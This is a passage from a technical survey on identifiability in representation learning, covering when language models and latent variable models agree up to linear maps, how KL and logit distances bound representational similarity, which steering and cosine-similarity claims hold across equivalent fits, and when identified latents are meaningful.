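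Adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the logits for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is why the theorem concerns differences between output vectors.

Lee and Kondor call such models behaviourally equivalent, a much stronger condition than having similar benchmark scores. They also prove an approximate version, in which close outputs imply a nearly linear relation. The error depends on how evenly the output layer responds to different directions. Whether the approximate version applies to real models depends on how one measures closeness.

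### No preferred axes, angles or lengths

Factor analysis leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined, so distances and angles between latent vectors are the same in every fit. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states that next-token prediction identifies the final representation at best up to an invertible linear map, which need not preserve distances or angles. Researchers often compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their representations, but in the three-class example the cosine for the same pair of inputs is 0 in one model and −0.71 in the other. A single coordinate, or the direction in which the representations vary most, can also differ between equivalent models.

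The linear map between equivalent models preserves some relations among representations. Parallel vectors stay parallel, and a representation midway between two others stays midway. The dot product of a representation with the difference between two output vectors is also the same in every equivalent model, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities.

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call this kind of guarantee statistical identifiability, meaning that every perfectly optimized run gives the same representation up to a stated class of maps. Structural identifiability means that every run recovers a particular unobserved quantity that generated the data. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues assumes nothing about how texts are generated, so it establishes only statistical identifiability.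 It also covers only the final representation, since earlier layers affect the output through nonlinear functions.

Whitening followed by independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Whitening transforms the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. Independent component analysis can then select axes up to order and sign if the whitened representation is suitably non-Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues prove that this procedure also works when two runs agree only approximately, with an error that depends on how closely the runs agreed beforehand.

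### Linear properties that equivalent models share

In many language models, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask whether a pattern like this in one model must appear in every model that makes the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues first extend the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have representations of different sizes. In the two-class example, deleting the second coordinate gives a one-dimensional model with the same predictions. The general method likewise sets aside the part of each representation that is orthogonal to every difference of output vectors, and the part of each difference that is orthogonal to every representation. In any two models with the same predictions, the remaining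 parts have the same number of dimensions and differ by an invertible linear map. They call this number the effective complexity, which is 1 for every version of the two-class model. The parts set aside can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

For the adjectives, the formula for the model gives

log [p(easy|s) / p(easiest|s)] = f(s)·(g(easy) − g(easiest))

after any text s. If the two difference vectors are parallel, so that one is β times the other, then the log ratio for "easy" and "easiest" is β times the one for "lucky" and "luckiest" after every text. The converse also holds in the directions that affect predictions. Parallel vectors therefore amount to a pattern in the predictions, so either all models with those predictions have them or none do. It is a demanding pattern, because a single β has to work after every possible text. It also need not involve meaning, and Marconato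 and colleagues point out that the vectors for random strings of characters could be parallel too.

Their main result concerns relational linearity, which is about what happens when a question follows a text. Let s be "All roads lead to Rome" and let q be "What is the written language?" A model represents q linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector b such that

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b

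for every text s, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. The representation of the text alone then already contains the information needed for the answer, in a form that a linear map can extract. Marconato and colleagues prove that all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, as long as the property involves only directions that affect predictions. When the diversity condition holds, all directions do.

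This result explains why equivalent models would share a linear property, but not why any model has one. Marconato and colleagues also point out that the theorem allows equivalent models to have arbitrarily large distortions in directions that do not affect predictions. Large distortions would dominate plots of representations along the directions of greatest variance, yet researchers often find parallel vectors in such plots. The distortions in real models are therefore probably small, perhaps because the diversity condition holds or because training makes some equivalent models more likely than others.

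### When predictions nearly agree

Two language models trained on the same text will not make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues argue that even perfect training might not produce the true distribution of text, because the representation may have too few dimensions to express it and because the exponential formula gives every token a positive probability, although some sequences never occur in real text. We therefore need to know whether nearly equal predictions imply a nearly linear relation between the models' representations.

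The usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is

Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)],

summed over the labels, and researchers average it over the inputs. If the first model generated the data, the KL divergence is the amount by which the second model's expected training loss exceeds the minimum. Training therefore pushes it down.

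Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like while their representations remain far from linearly related. A simplified version of their construction has four labels and a two-dimensional representation. Fit A places the output vectors for "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship" on a circle of radius ρ, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Fit B swaps the vectors for "dog" and "truck". Both fits represent a picture by a unit vector pointing towards its label's output vector.

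For a picture of a cat, both fits give "cat" a logit of ρ and "ship" a logit of 0. Fit A gives "dog" 0 and "truck" −ρ, while Fit B gives "dog" −ρ and "truck" 0. Pictures with the other labels give the same values in the table below, by symmetry. The last column is the square root of the summed squared differences between the logits.

| ρ | Probability of the correct label, both fits | KL divergence | Distance between logits |
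|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

As ρ grows, the KL divergence goes to zero, but the representations do not change, and no linear map takes one fit's representations to the other's. In Fit A, the representations of cats and trucks point in opposite directions. A linear map would keep them opposite, but in Fit B they are at right angles. The fits' predictions differ only on wrong labels. At ρ = 10, Fit A gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability that Fit B does for a picture of a cat, but both probabilities are so small that the difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

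In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues also show that if each input has a single correct label, two models can both reach an arbitrarily small training loss with representations that are far from linearly related.

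Trained networks with similar performance can also have different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions can have different representations. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and a model with thousands of dimensions may behave differently.

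### Distances that do control the representation

Nielsen and colleagues looked for a measure of closeness that guarantees similar representations. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares log probabilities, so a disagreement about an improbable label counts as much as one about a probable label. For each label, it rescales the two models' log probabilities and measures how much the difference between them varies across inputs. It then repeats the comparison with labels and inputs swapped, and takes the largest value. In the simulations, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

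If the distance is at most ε, then a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. In a synthetic task, networks with wider layers ended up closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues likewise report that representations came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training.

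A simpler measure, the logit distance, is the root mean square difference between the two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero for every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation. The guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary in one of the M directions, which means the diversity condition nearly fails.

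A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only if no label's probability falls below some positive number τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 23,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

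The follow-up also tests this in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, students trained to minimize the KL divergence reached 48 per cent accuracy and a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, while students trained to minimize the squared logit distance reached 49 per cent and 0.76.

On a set of synthetic bird pictures, linear classifiers could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation. On the representations of students trained on the KL divergence, the classifiers did barely better than chance. On those of the best students trained on logits, they came within 17 percentage points of their result on the teacher. Some of the gap between the two kinds of student may be due to optimization, because the students trained on logits also had the lower KL divergence on these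 pictures.

### Behaviour that the loss hardly measures

The KL divergence can also fail to reflect large differences in behaviour. In *Position*, a paper on the theory of language models, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) first consider texts that never occur in the training data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as "aabb", which consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt like "abaa" has an a after a b, so it has probability zero in the data, and the loss does not depend on how the model continues it.

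The trained models nevertheless completed 43.7 per cent of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, given extra training with helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but followed this rule at very different rates. The linear identifiability theorem therefore allows two models to agree on every text that occurs and still represent other texts in unrelated ways, because their predictions on those texts may differ.

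Giving every text a positive probability removes the exact ambiguity, but in practice a model can match the training distribution very closely and still behave differently. Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution ε-non-identifiable if another distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks it. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier work had shown that a model that exactly matches a certain kind of training distribution has this ability when the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues alter that distribution only for long prompts of this kind, making the second most probable answer the most probable. Such prompts become rarer as they get longer, so the KL divergence goes to zero, but the altered model still answers them incorrectly.

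This proof shows only that such a model exists, and training may rarely or never find it. Large language models do learn in context, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive biases. These are properties of the architecture and training method that make some solutions more likely than others with the same loss.

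## Which statements about a latent variable survive the remaining ambiguity

When the data determine a representation only up to a class of transformations, some conclusions drawn from it depend on which fit a researcher has. Under Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general test, a conclusion is safe if every equally good fit yields it.

### Task identifiability

Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe any use of a latent space as a task with two steps. A selection function s picks some latent points, such as the representations of certain observations. A second function t then computes an output from the model, the observations and those points. The output might be a picture, a number or the result of a statistical test. Write θ for a fit. By their Definition 3, the task is identifiable if

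t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

for all observations x and all pairs of fits θ and θ′ that give the data the same distribution. Two research groups with different but equivalent fits then reach the same conclusion.

Proposition 3.1 turns this into a condition on the indeterminacy transformations. Let gθ be the fit that results from applying such a transformation g to the latent coordinates and compensating in the generator. The task is identifiable if two equations hold for every g:

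- s(gθ, x) = g(s(θ, x)), so the selected points move with the coordinates.
- t(gθ, x, g(z)) = t(θ, x, z), so moving the model and the points together does not change the output.

In a strongly identifiable model, every task is identifiable.

### Two laboratories

Suppose that laboratories a and b fit a model that the data determine only up to an invertible linear map, and that their latent coordinates satisfy

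z_b = A z_a, with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

This is the matrix from the three-class example. Suppose also that laboratory a's coordinates happen to be the size and brightness of an object in a picture. Laboratory b's first coordinate is then size plus brightness, and its second is brightness. A picture at (2, 1) for a is at (3, 1) for b. To generate a picture, b's generator subtracts the second coordinate from the first and then does what a's generator does.

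Xi and Bloem-Reddy first consider the task of generating an observation from a fixed latent point. If both laboratories choose the point (0, 1), a gets an object of size 0 and brightness 1, while b gets one of size −1 and brightness 1. The task fails the first condition because the laboratories chose the point without reference to any observation, so it does not change with the coordinates. Interventions that set a latent variable to a chosen value have the same problem. However, both laboratories get the same picture if they generate it from the midpoint between the representations of two observed pictures, because a linear map sends midpoints to midpoints.

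Their second task is common in papers on disentanglement. A researcher takes the representation of an observed picture, adds δ to one coordinate, and generates a new picture. When b adds 1 to its first coordinate, the size rises by 1 and the brightness stays the same, exactly as when a does so. When b adds 1 to its second coordinate, the change in a's coordinates is

A⁻¹(0, 1) = (−1, 1),

so the object gets brighter and also shrinks. Yet b's second coordinate measures brightness alone. Its first coordinate, which mixes the two properties, is the one whose shift changes only size. A coordinate can therefore be a clean measurement of a property without being a clean way to change it.

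In general, the two laboratories get the same picture from a shift along axis k only if shifting before the transform has the same effect as shifting after it:

g(z + δe_k) = g(z) + δe_k

for every z and δ, where e_k is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. This means that g(z) − z does not depend on z_k. In the example, g(z) − z = (z₂, 0), which does not depend on z₁, so shifts along the first axis agree. If shifts along all axes are to agree, g(z) − z must be constant, and g is a translation.

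Even rescaling makes this task fail. If b's coordinate is twice a's, adding 1 to b's coordinate is equivalent to adding ½ to a's. When the ambiguity is limited to reordering, rescaling and shifts, the laboratories can fix this by matching the order and signs of their coordinates and changing each coordinate by one standard deviation instead of a fixed number.

The third task is causal discovery. Suppose a researcher has measured the temperature and altitude of many places and wants to know which affects the other. The researcher fits a model with two independent latent variables. If altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, one latent variable determines altitude, and the other represents the remaining influences on temperature. Altitude should then be independent of the second latent variable, and the researcher can check this with a statistical test.

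This test gives the same result if each latent variable is determined only up to a one-to-one function, because applying such a function to a variable does not change what it is independent of. Reordering the variables is also harmless, because causal discovery can find the correct order. But the test can fail if the variables are mixed. Let z₁ be the remaining influences on temperature and z₂ the variable that determines altitude. Laboratory b's first coordinate is z₁ + z₂, which depends on altitude, so b would miss the relationship. The method therefore uses a model that requires independent latent variables, which would exclude b's fit.

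### Adding mean differences and adding probe weights

Xi and Bloem-Reddy discuss generative models, but the reasoning behind Proposition 3.1 also applies to language models if we count fits as equivalent when they make the same predictions. The two laboratories now have language models whose final representations satisfy h_b = A h_a. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its representation of a text. Only one of the two common ways to choose this vector is safe.

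One is to average the representations of texts that have some property, such as being in French, and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Suppose these averages are (3, 2) and (2, 0) for a, a difference of (1, 2). For the same texts, b's averages are (5, 2) and (2, 0), a difference of (3, 2), which is A(1, 2). Adding the difference to the representation of a new text gives

A h_a + A(1, 2) = A(h_a + (1, 2)),

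so the two representations still correspond after the change and lead to the same predictions. If the representations also differ by a shift, it cancels in the subtraction.

The other way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that scores a text by the dot product w·h, and then add the weight vector w to the representation. Suppose a's probe has weights (1, 0). To give every text the same score, b's probe must have weights

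(A⁻¹)ᵀ(1, 0) = (1, −1).

The two probes are equally good for reading the property. But if b adds (1, −1) to its representation, the change in a's coordinates is

A⁻¹(1, −1) = (2, −1),

whereas a adds (1, 0). In the three-class example, an input at (2, 1) starts with a probability of 67 per cent for class 2. Laboratory a's change raises it to 84 per cent and b's raises it to 96 per cent. Laboratory b's change also lowers the logit of class 3, which a's leaves alone.

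Suppose two representations are related by b = Aa, where A is an invertible matrix, and a probe reads a feature from a using the vector w. The matching probe vector for b is A⁻ᵀw. Shifting b by that vector is equivalent to shifting a by (AᵀA)⁻¹w, which equals w for every probe only if A is a rotation or reflection. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive the same rules for how probes and shifts transform. They also prove that no fixed method can convert probes into shifts consistently under all invertible linear maps unless it uses additional structure such as an inner product.

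Training a probe can introduce the problem even if nobody uses the probe for steering. Training often includes a penalty on the squared length of w to keep the weights small. The weights (1, 0) have squared length 1 and (1, −1) have squared length 2, so the penalty favours different probes in the two laboratories.

Researchers have nevertheless used probe weights as steering vectors. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that steers with both kinds of vector and compares them by cosine similarity. They also discuss inference-time intervention, a method for making language models more truthful. Its developers tried both kinds and scaled each vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. This removes the dependence on overall scale, but a general linear map still changes the direction.

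Adding a mean difference to a representation is safe, but projecting it out is not. Some researchers remove a property by deleting each representation's component along the difference vector, and this depends on angles. If laboratory a has the difference (0, 1) and the representation (2, 1), deletion leaves (2, 0). In laboratory b's coordinates, the same difference is (1, 1) and the same representation is (3, 1). Deletion there leaves (1, −1), which corresponds to (2, −1) in a's coordinates instead of (2, 0).

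Yao and colleagues accept that a vector which successfully steers one trained model does so regardless of what would happen in other models. But they argue that the result is then a fact about that training run, and that anyone who claims more must show that it holds across runs. The derivation is also limited because researchers usually steer intermediate layers, which the linear identifiability theorem does not cover.

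### Claims and classes of ambiguity

The table shows the results of the same test for several kinds of claim. The last two columns are for laboratories that have already matched the order of their coordinates.

| Claim | Rotations and reflections | Invertible linear maps and shifts | Reordering, rescaling and shifts | Reordering and a one-to-one function of each variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of the representation predicts a property | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
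| A named coordinate measures one property | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| An observed variable is independent of a coordinate | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Two representations have a certain cosine similarity | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two representations are a certain distance apart | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Adding a difference of class means has a certain effect | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
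| Adding probe weights has a certain effect | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Adding 1 to a coordinate has a certain effect | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If a generative model allows every map that preserves the prior, including the spiral, none of these claims is safe.

Factor analysis supports claims about cosines but not about named axes, and for independent component analysis it is the other way round.

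An analysis with several steps is usually unaffected by the remaining ambiguity only if every step is. Canonical correlation, for example, gives the same value under any invertible linear map. SVCCA, a popular variant, first discards the directions in which the representations vary least. Yao and colleagues point out that with this step the value is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, because a linear map can change which directions those are.

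### Cosine similarity

Researchers have proposed several ways to make angles and distances meaningful despite the ambiguity. The problem is easiest to see in recommender systems, many of which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) study what happens when practitioners compare two items by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

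Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinate by 3 raises the cosine to 0.8, and dividing by 3 instead lowers it to −0.8.

Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale dimensions depends on the penalty that limits overfitting. If the penalty applies to the predictions, any rescaling gives an equally good solution. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one choice of scales makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, only rotations remain and the cosines are unique. But the second penalty gave worse predictions on new data in earlier experiments. Steck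 and colleagues also leave open whether the unique cosines measure similarity well.

Their analysis covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They suggest comparing items by the model's predictions for them, which do not depend on the scales, or training the model on cosine similarity from the start.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) develops the second remedy. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate will usually violate the constraint. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. Bouhsine claims to prove that no rescaling can satisfy the constraint, but there are exceptions. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) still have length 1 after we multiply their first coordinates by 1.3 and their second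 by 0.56, and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.69. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, so the result should hold when there are many items in varied directions.

### The causal inner product

Language models have the same freedom in their representations and output vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that training does not single out an inner product, the rule for computing angles and lengths. They propose choosing one that reflects how concepts relate in meaning.

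Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable, should have directions at right angles. Male–female and English–French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, since a word cannot change in both ways at once. A concept's direction is the one shared by differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".

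Finding the inner product from this principle alone would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues therefore assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. If we learn that a random word is French, for example, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1, acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so. The result is

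⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

This inner product passes the test of Proposition 3.1 because a linear change of the output vectors also changes Σ, and the two changes cancel, so both laboratories compute the same value. They can also consistently turn a probe into a shift by multiplying the probe's weights by Σ⁻¹. In the three-class example, a's probe (1, 0) becomes (6, 3) and b's probe (1, −1) becomes (9, 3). These are the same shift because A(6, 3) = (9, 3).

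Two laboratories could also agree on a different inner product with this property, such as one that weights words by their frequency. Their agreement therefore does not show that the angles reflect meaning, so we need evidence from real models. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, except within groups of related concepts, such as verb forms. After the words "Long live the", adding the converted male–female direction made "queen" the most probable next word instead of "king". In another test, adding this direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

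The right angles are weak evidence because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined this work and its extension to more than 900 concepts arranged in a hierarchy, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They report that the same patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. The steering results are better evidence that the directions are useful, but like the theory, they concern only the final representation.

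### Distances along the data

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, take their geometry from the observations instead. Their approach identifies the distances between latent points but not the points' coordinates. It works for generative models with flexible nonlinear generators, where even the spiral is possible.

The length of a path in latent space is the length of the curve that the generator maps it to in the space of observations. The distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest such curve. In the two-laboratory example, take the simplest generator for a, f_a(z) = z, and the points (2, 1) and (2, 2), which are 1 apart. For b the same points are (3, 1) and (4, 2), which are 1.41 apart by ordinary distance. But b's generator maps the straight path between them to the line from (2, 1) to (2, 2),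 so the distance measured through the generator is also 1.

With a nonlinear generator, the observations usually lie on a curved surface, and the distance between two of them is the length of the shortest curve that stays on it. For example, the ends of a half circle of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the curve, although the straight line between them has length 2. Equivalent fits generate the same surface, so they agree on all such distances. Because f_a(z) = f_b(g(z)), the chain rule implies that a small step in a's space and the corresponding step in b's space produce the same change in the observation. Angles and volumes measured this way are also identifiable.

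Like Theorem 2.2, this result requires injective generators with the same image, but ordinary VAEs need not be injective. The generators must also be smooth, and a small step in any latent direction must change the observation. The result also assumes a bounded latent space, but this is a technicality. The researcher must also choose how to measure distances between observations, and this choice affects every latent distance. For gene activity, raw counts and their logarithms would give different latent distances. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units that suggest a suitable measure, and that stating the measure makes the analysis more transparent.

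They also argue that straight-line distances in latent space are identifiable only if the generated surface is flat. This is true if those distances must also match distances along the surface. Without that requirement, the claim is too strong, because freezing the priors in enough environments makes the latent coordinates, and hence their straight-line distances, unique even when the surface is curved.

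To test the method, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. They did this for handwritten digits, with an injective generator, and for photographs of faces, with an ordinary VAE. On both data sets, distances along the surface varied less between runs, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did. The reported p-values are 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that the surface distances vary less. The t-statistics, −8.64 and −22.33, are strong evidence that they do. Surface distances take more computation, because each one requires a search for the shortest path.

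The method does little to support claims about independence. Distances and angles along a surface do not determine coordinate axes, so they do not split a representation into variables. A biologist could use them to measure how far apart two cells are, but not to identify which biological process accounts for the difference.

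## Whether an identified latent variable is a meaningful feature

When a biologist labels a latent coordinate "cell division", the label is a claim about cells. An identifiability theorem only relates equally good fits to one another, so the claim needs further premises:

1. A real latent variable generated the data.
2. The model class contains the process that generated them.
3. The data determine the variable up to a stated class of transformations.
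4. The claim about the variable is true in every fit that the class allows.
5. The variable's coordinates are ones that people can understand.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) is optimistic about this argument, holding that if each learned variable corresponds to a single true one, the learned concepts are equivalent to the true variables, and that this is enough for interpretation and control. Moran and Aragam regard identifiability as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. The two positions are compatible if the first assumes the argument's other premises.

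A model may not always need to be identifiable for its estimates to be interpreted. Hyvärinen and colleagues write that it seems futile to interpret the estimates from an unidentifiable model. They are right about interpreting named coordinates, but their statement is too strong for the claims about angles that factor analysis supports.

### Unique representations that mix their sources

Suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, produce the observations

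x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the observed variables with the greatest variance, among weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.85 and 0.53, so the first component is

0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂ = 0.85s₁ + 1.38s₂.

With enough data, every laboratory finds this component, up to its sign. But it correlates at 0.85 with s₂ and 0.53 with s₁, so a researcher who named it after s₂ would attribute to s₂ variation that comes from s₁.

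The component also depends on the units of measurement. The table shows the effect of multiplying x₁ by 10. It also shows what a triangular generator with a standard Gaussian prior gives for the same data when the sources are Gaussian.

| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.85s₁ + 1.38s₂ | −0.53s₁ + 0.32s₂ |
| PCA, with x₁ multiplied by 10 | 9.99s₁ + 10.04s₂ | −0.50s₁ + 0.50s₂ |
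| Triangular generator, x₁ listed first | 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂ | −0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂ |
| Triangular generator, x₂ listed first | s₂ | s₁ |

Each row is unique, except that PCA leaves the signs undetermined. Listing x₂ first happens to recover the sources, but both orders fit the data perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

Independent component analysis would recover the sources if they were not Gaussian, because its assumptions match the process that produced x. A unique solution alone does not show that a method's assumptions match that process.

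### Real latent variables

Latent variables literally generated the data when the data are pictures from a rendering program, which stores a number for each object's size and uses it to compute the pixels. For photographs, gene activity or text, the claim that latent variables generated the data is a hypothesis. According to *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization* (2016), latent variables are typically mathematical constructs. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that anyone who hopes to recover "true" factors takes the philosophical position that latent variables are objectively real.

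Even when a known program renders the images, it can be unclear which variables are the true ones. Suppose a program draws rectangles by picking the logarithms of width and height independently, each from a uniform distribution. Area and aspect ratio describe the same rectangles equally well, but their logarithms are not independent, so a method that looks for independent variables selects width and height. If the program instead picked the logarithms of area and aspect ratio independently, the method would select those, although any given rectangle would look the same. The selected variables therefore depend on how the program sampled the rectangles, and could change with a different collection.

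Joshi and colleagues accept this conclusion. They treat ground-truth variables as formal reference variables that specify which distinctions a researcher could recover from the available variation and assumptions. On this view, an identifiability theorem describes a class of structures consistent with that variation and those assumptions, rather than one correct set of concepts.

A realist can reply that some descriptions are better than others because interventions act on the variables they describe. In the genomics experiments that Moran and Aragam describe, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch particular genes on or off, then measure the activity of all genes in each cell. If switching off one gene changed only one latent variable, that would be some evidence that the variable corresponds to a separate mechanism in the cell. But this evidence would come from outside the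 model, and the identifiability theorem would not provide it.

The task-based test of Xi and Bloem-Reddy doesn't require the latent variables to be real or the model to be correct, but it supports weaker conclusions. For example, the first principal component above passes the test for any task that ignores its sign, even though it is a mixture.

Measured covariates offer another way to attach meaning to latent variables. *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization* develops a method that links the latent variables of a factor model to such covariates. This can work even when the axes are not identifiable. In the two-gene example of factor analysis, a covariate that follows z₁ in Fit A follows (u₁ + u₂)/√2 in Fit B, which is the same quantity. The researcher can therefore say which direction predicts the covariate without knowing which axes are correct, although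 the direction may represent something else that is correlated with the covariate.

### Statistical and structural identifiability

The premise that the model class contains the true process separates structural from statistical identifiability. The formal definitions by Nelson and colleagues allow for a small error. Let f and f′ be the representations from any two training runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss, and let H be a group of transformations, such as the rotations. The model is statistically identifiable up to H and an error of ε if some h in H satisfies

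‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for all inputs x, apart from a set of probability zero. For structural identifiability, let u(x) be the latent vector under which x is most probable, given the process that really generated the data. Every optimal run must then satisfy

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε

for some h in H.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h(f(x)) and h′(f′(x)) both equal u(x), then f(x) = h⁻¹(h′(f′(x))), and applying h′ and then h⁻¹ is also a transformation in the group H. If h(f(x)) and h′(f′(x)) are only within δ of u(x), and H contains only rotations, then f(x) is within 2δ of h⁻¹(h′(f′(x))). For other groups, this bound is multiplied by the largest factor by which a transformation in the group can stretch distances.

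The converse fails because u does not appear in the definition of statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression on data from a nonlinear process. For example, let y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, fitting a straight line by least squares always gives y = x − 1/6. The slope of 1 is uniquely determined even though the process has no constant slope.

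The line does recover the best linear approximation to the process, which Nelson and colleagues count as structurally identifiable. However, that approximation depends on the sample of inputs as well as the process. If x is spread evenly between 1 and 2 instead, the slope is 3. A latent variable from a misspecified model may likewise summarize one dataset well and mean something different in another.

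In independent component analysis (ICA), statistical and structural identifiability are easy to confuse. Comon's theorem is a statistical result because it compares two solutions with independent sources. But if the data did not come from a linear mixture of independent sources, there may be no such solution to compare. Nelson and colleagues therefore find few results for linear ICA that establish one kind of identifiability without the other. They trace structural identifiability to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) asked whether only one structure in a model could have generated the observed distribution. This question presupposes that the model contains the true structure.

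Comparing training runs can thus show that a model is not structurally identifiable up to the class, because well-optimized runs would then differ by more than the class allows. It cannot show that the runs are correct, since they may all have converged to the same wrong solution. The same applies to the feature dictionaries that researchers train on the activations of language models.

### From agreement to recovery

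Nelson and colleagues also prove a theorem about structural recovery, their Theorem 3, for an autoencoder. This is a network with an encoder that compresses each input into a latent vector and a decoder that reconstructs the input from it. The theorem assumes that

- the true latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1,
- the true generator is smooth and injective, and stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + δ,
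- the decoder obeys a similar limit, and
- the autoencoder is flexible enough to represent the true solution and reconstructs every input perfectly.

The encoder's representation is then close to the true latent vector up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Whitening and ICA then approximately recover the individual variables, up to their order and signs.

To see why, suppose we generate an observation from a true latent vector and then encode it. Because the reconstruction is perfect, encoding the observation is the same as inverting the decoder. The true generator and the inverse decoder both nearly preserve small distances, so their composition does too. A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to rigid. The spiral that made the unrestricted VAE fail is far from rigid, since it stretches small outward steps by a factor of 1.86 at a distance of 1 from the origin.

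Before ICA, the guaranteed error is at most

c · √(2δ + δ²) · Δ,

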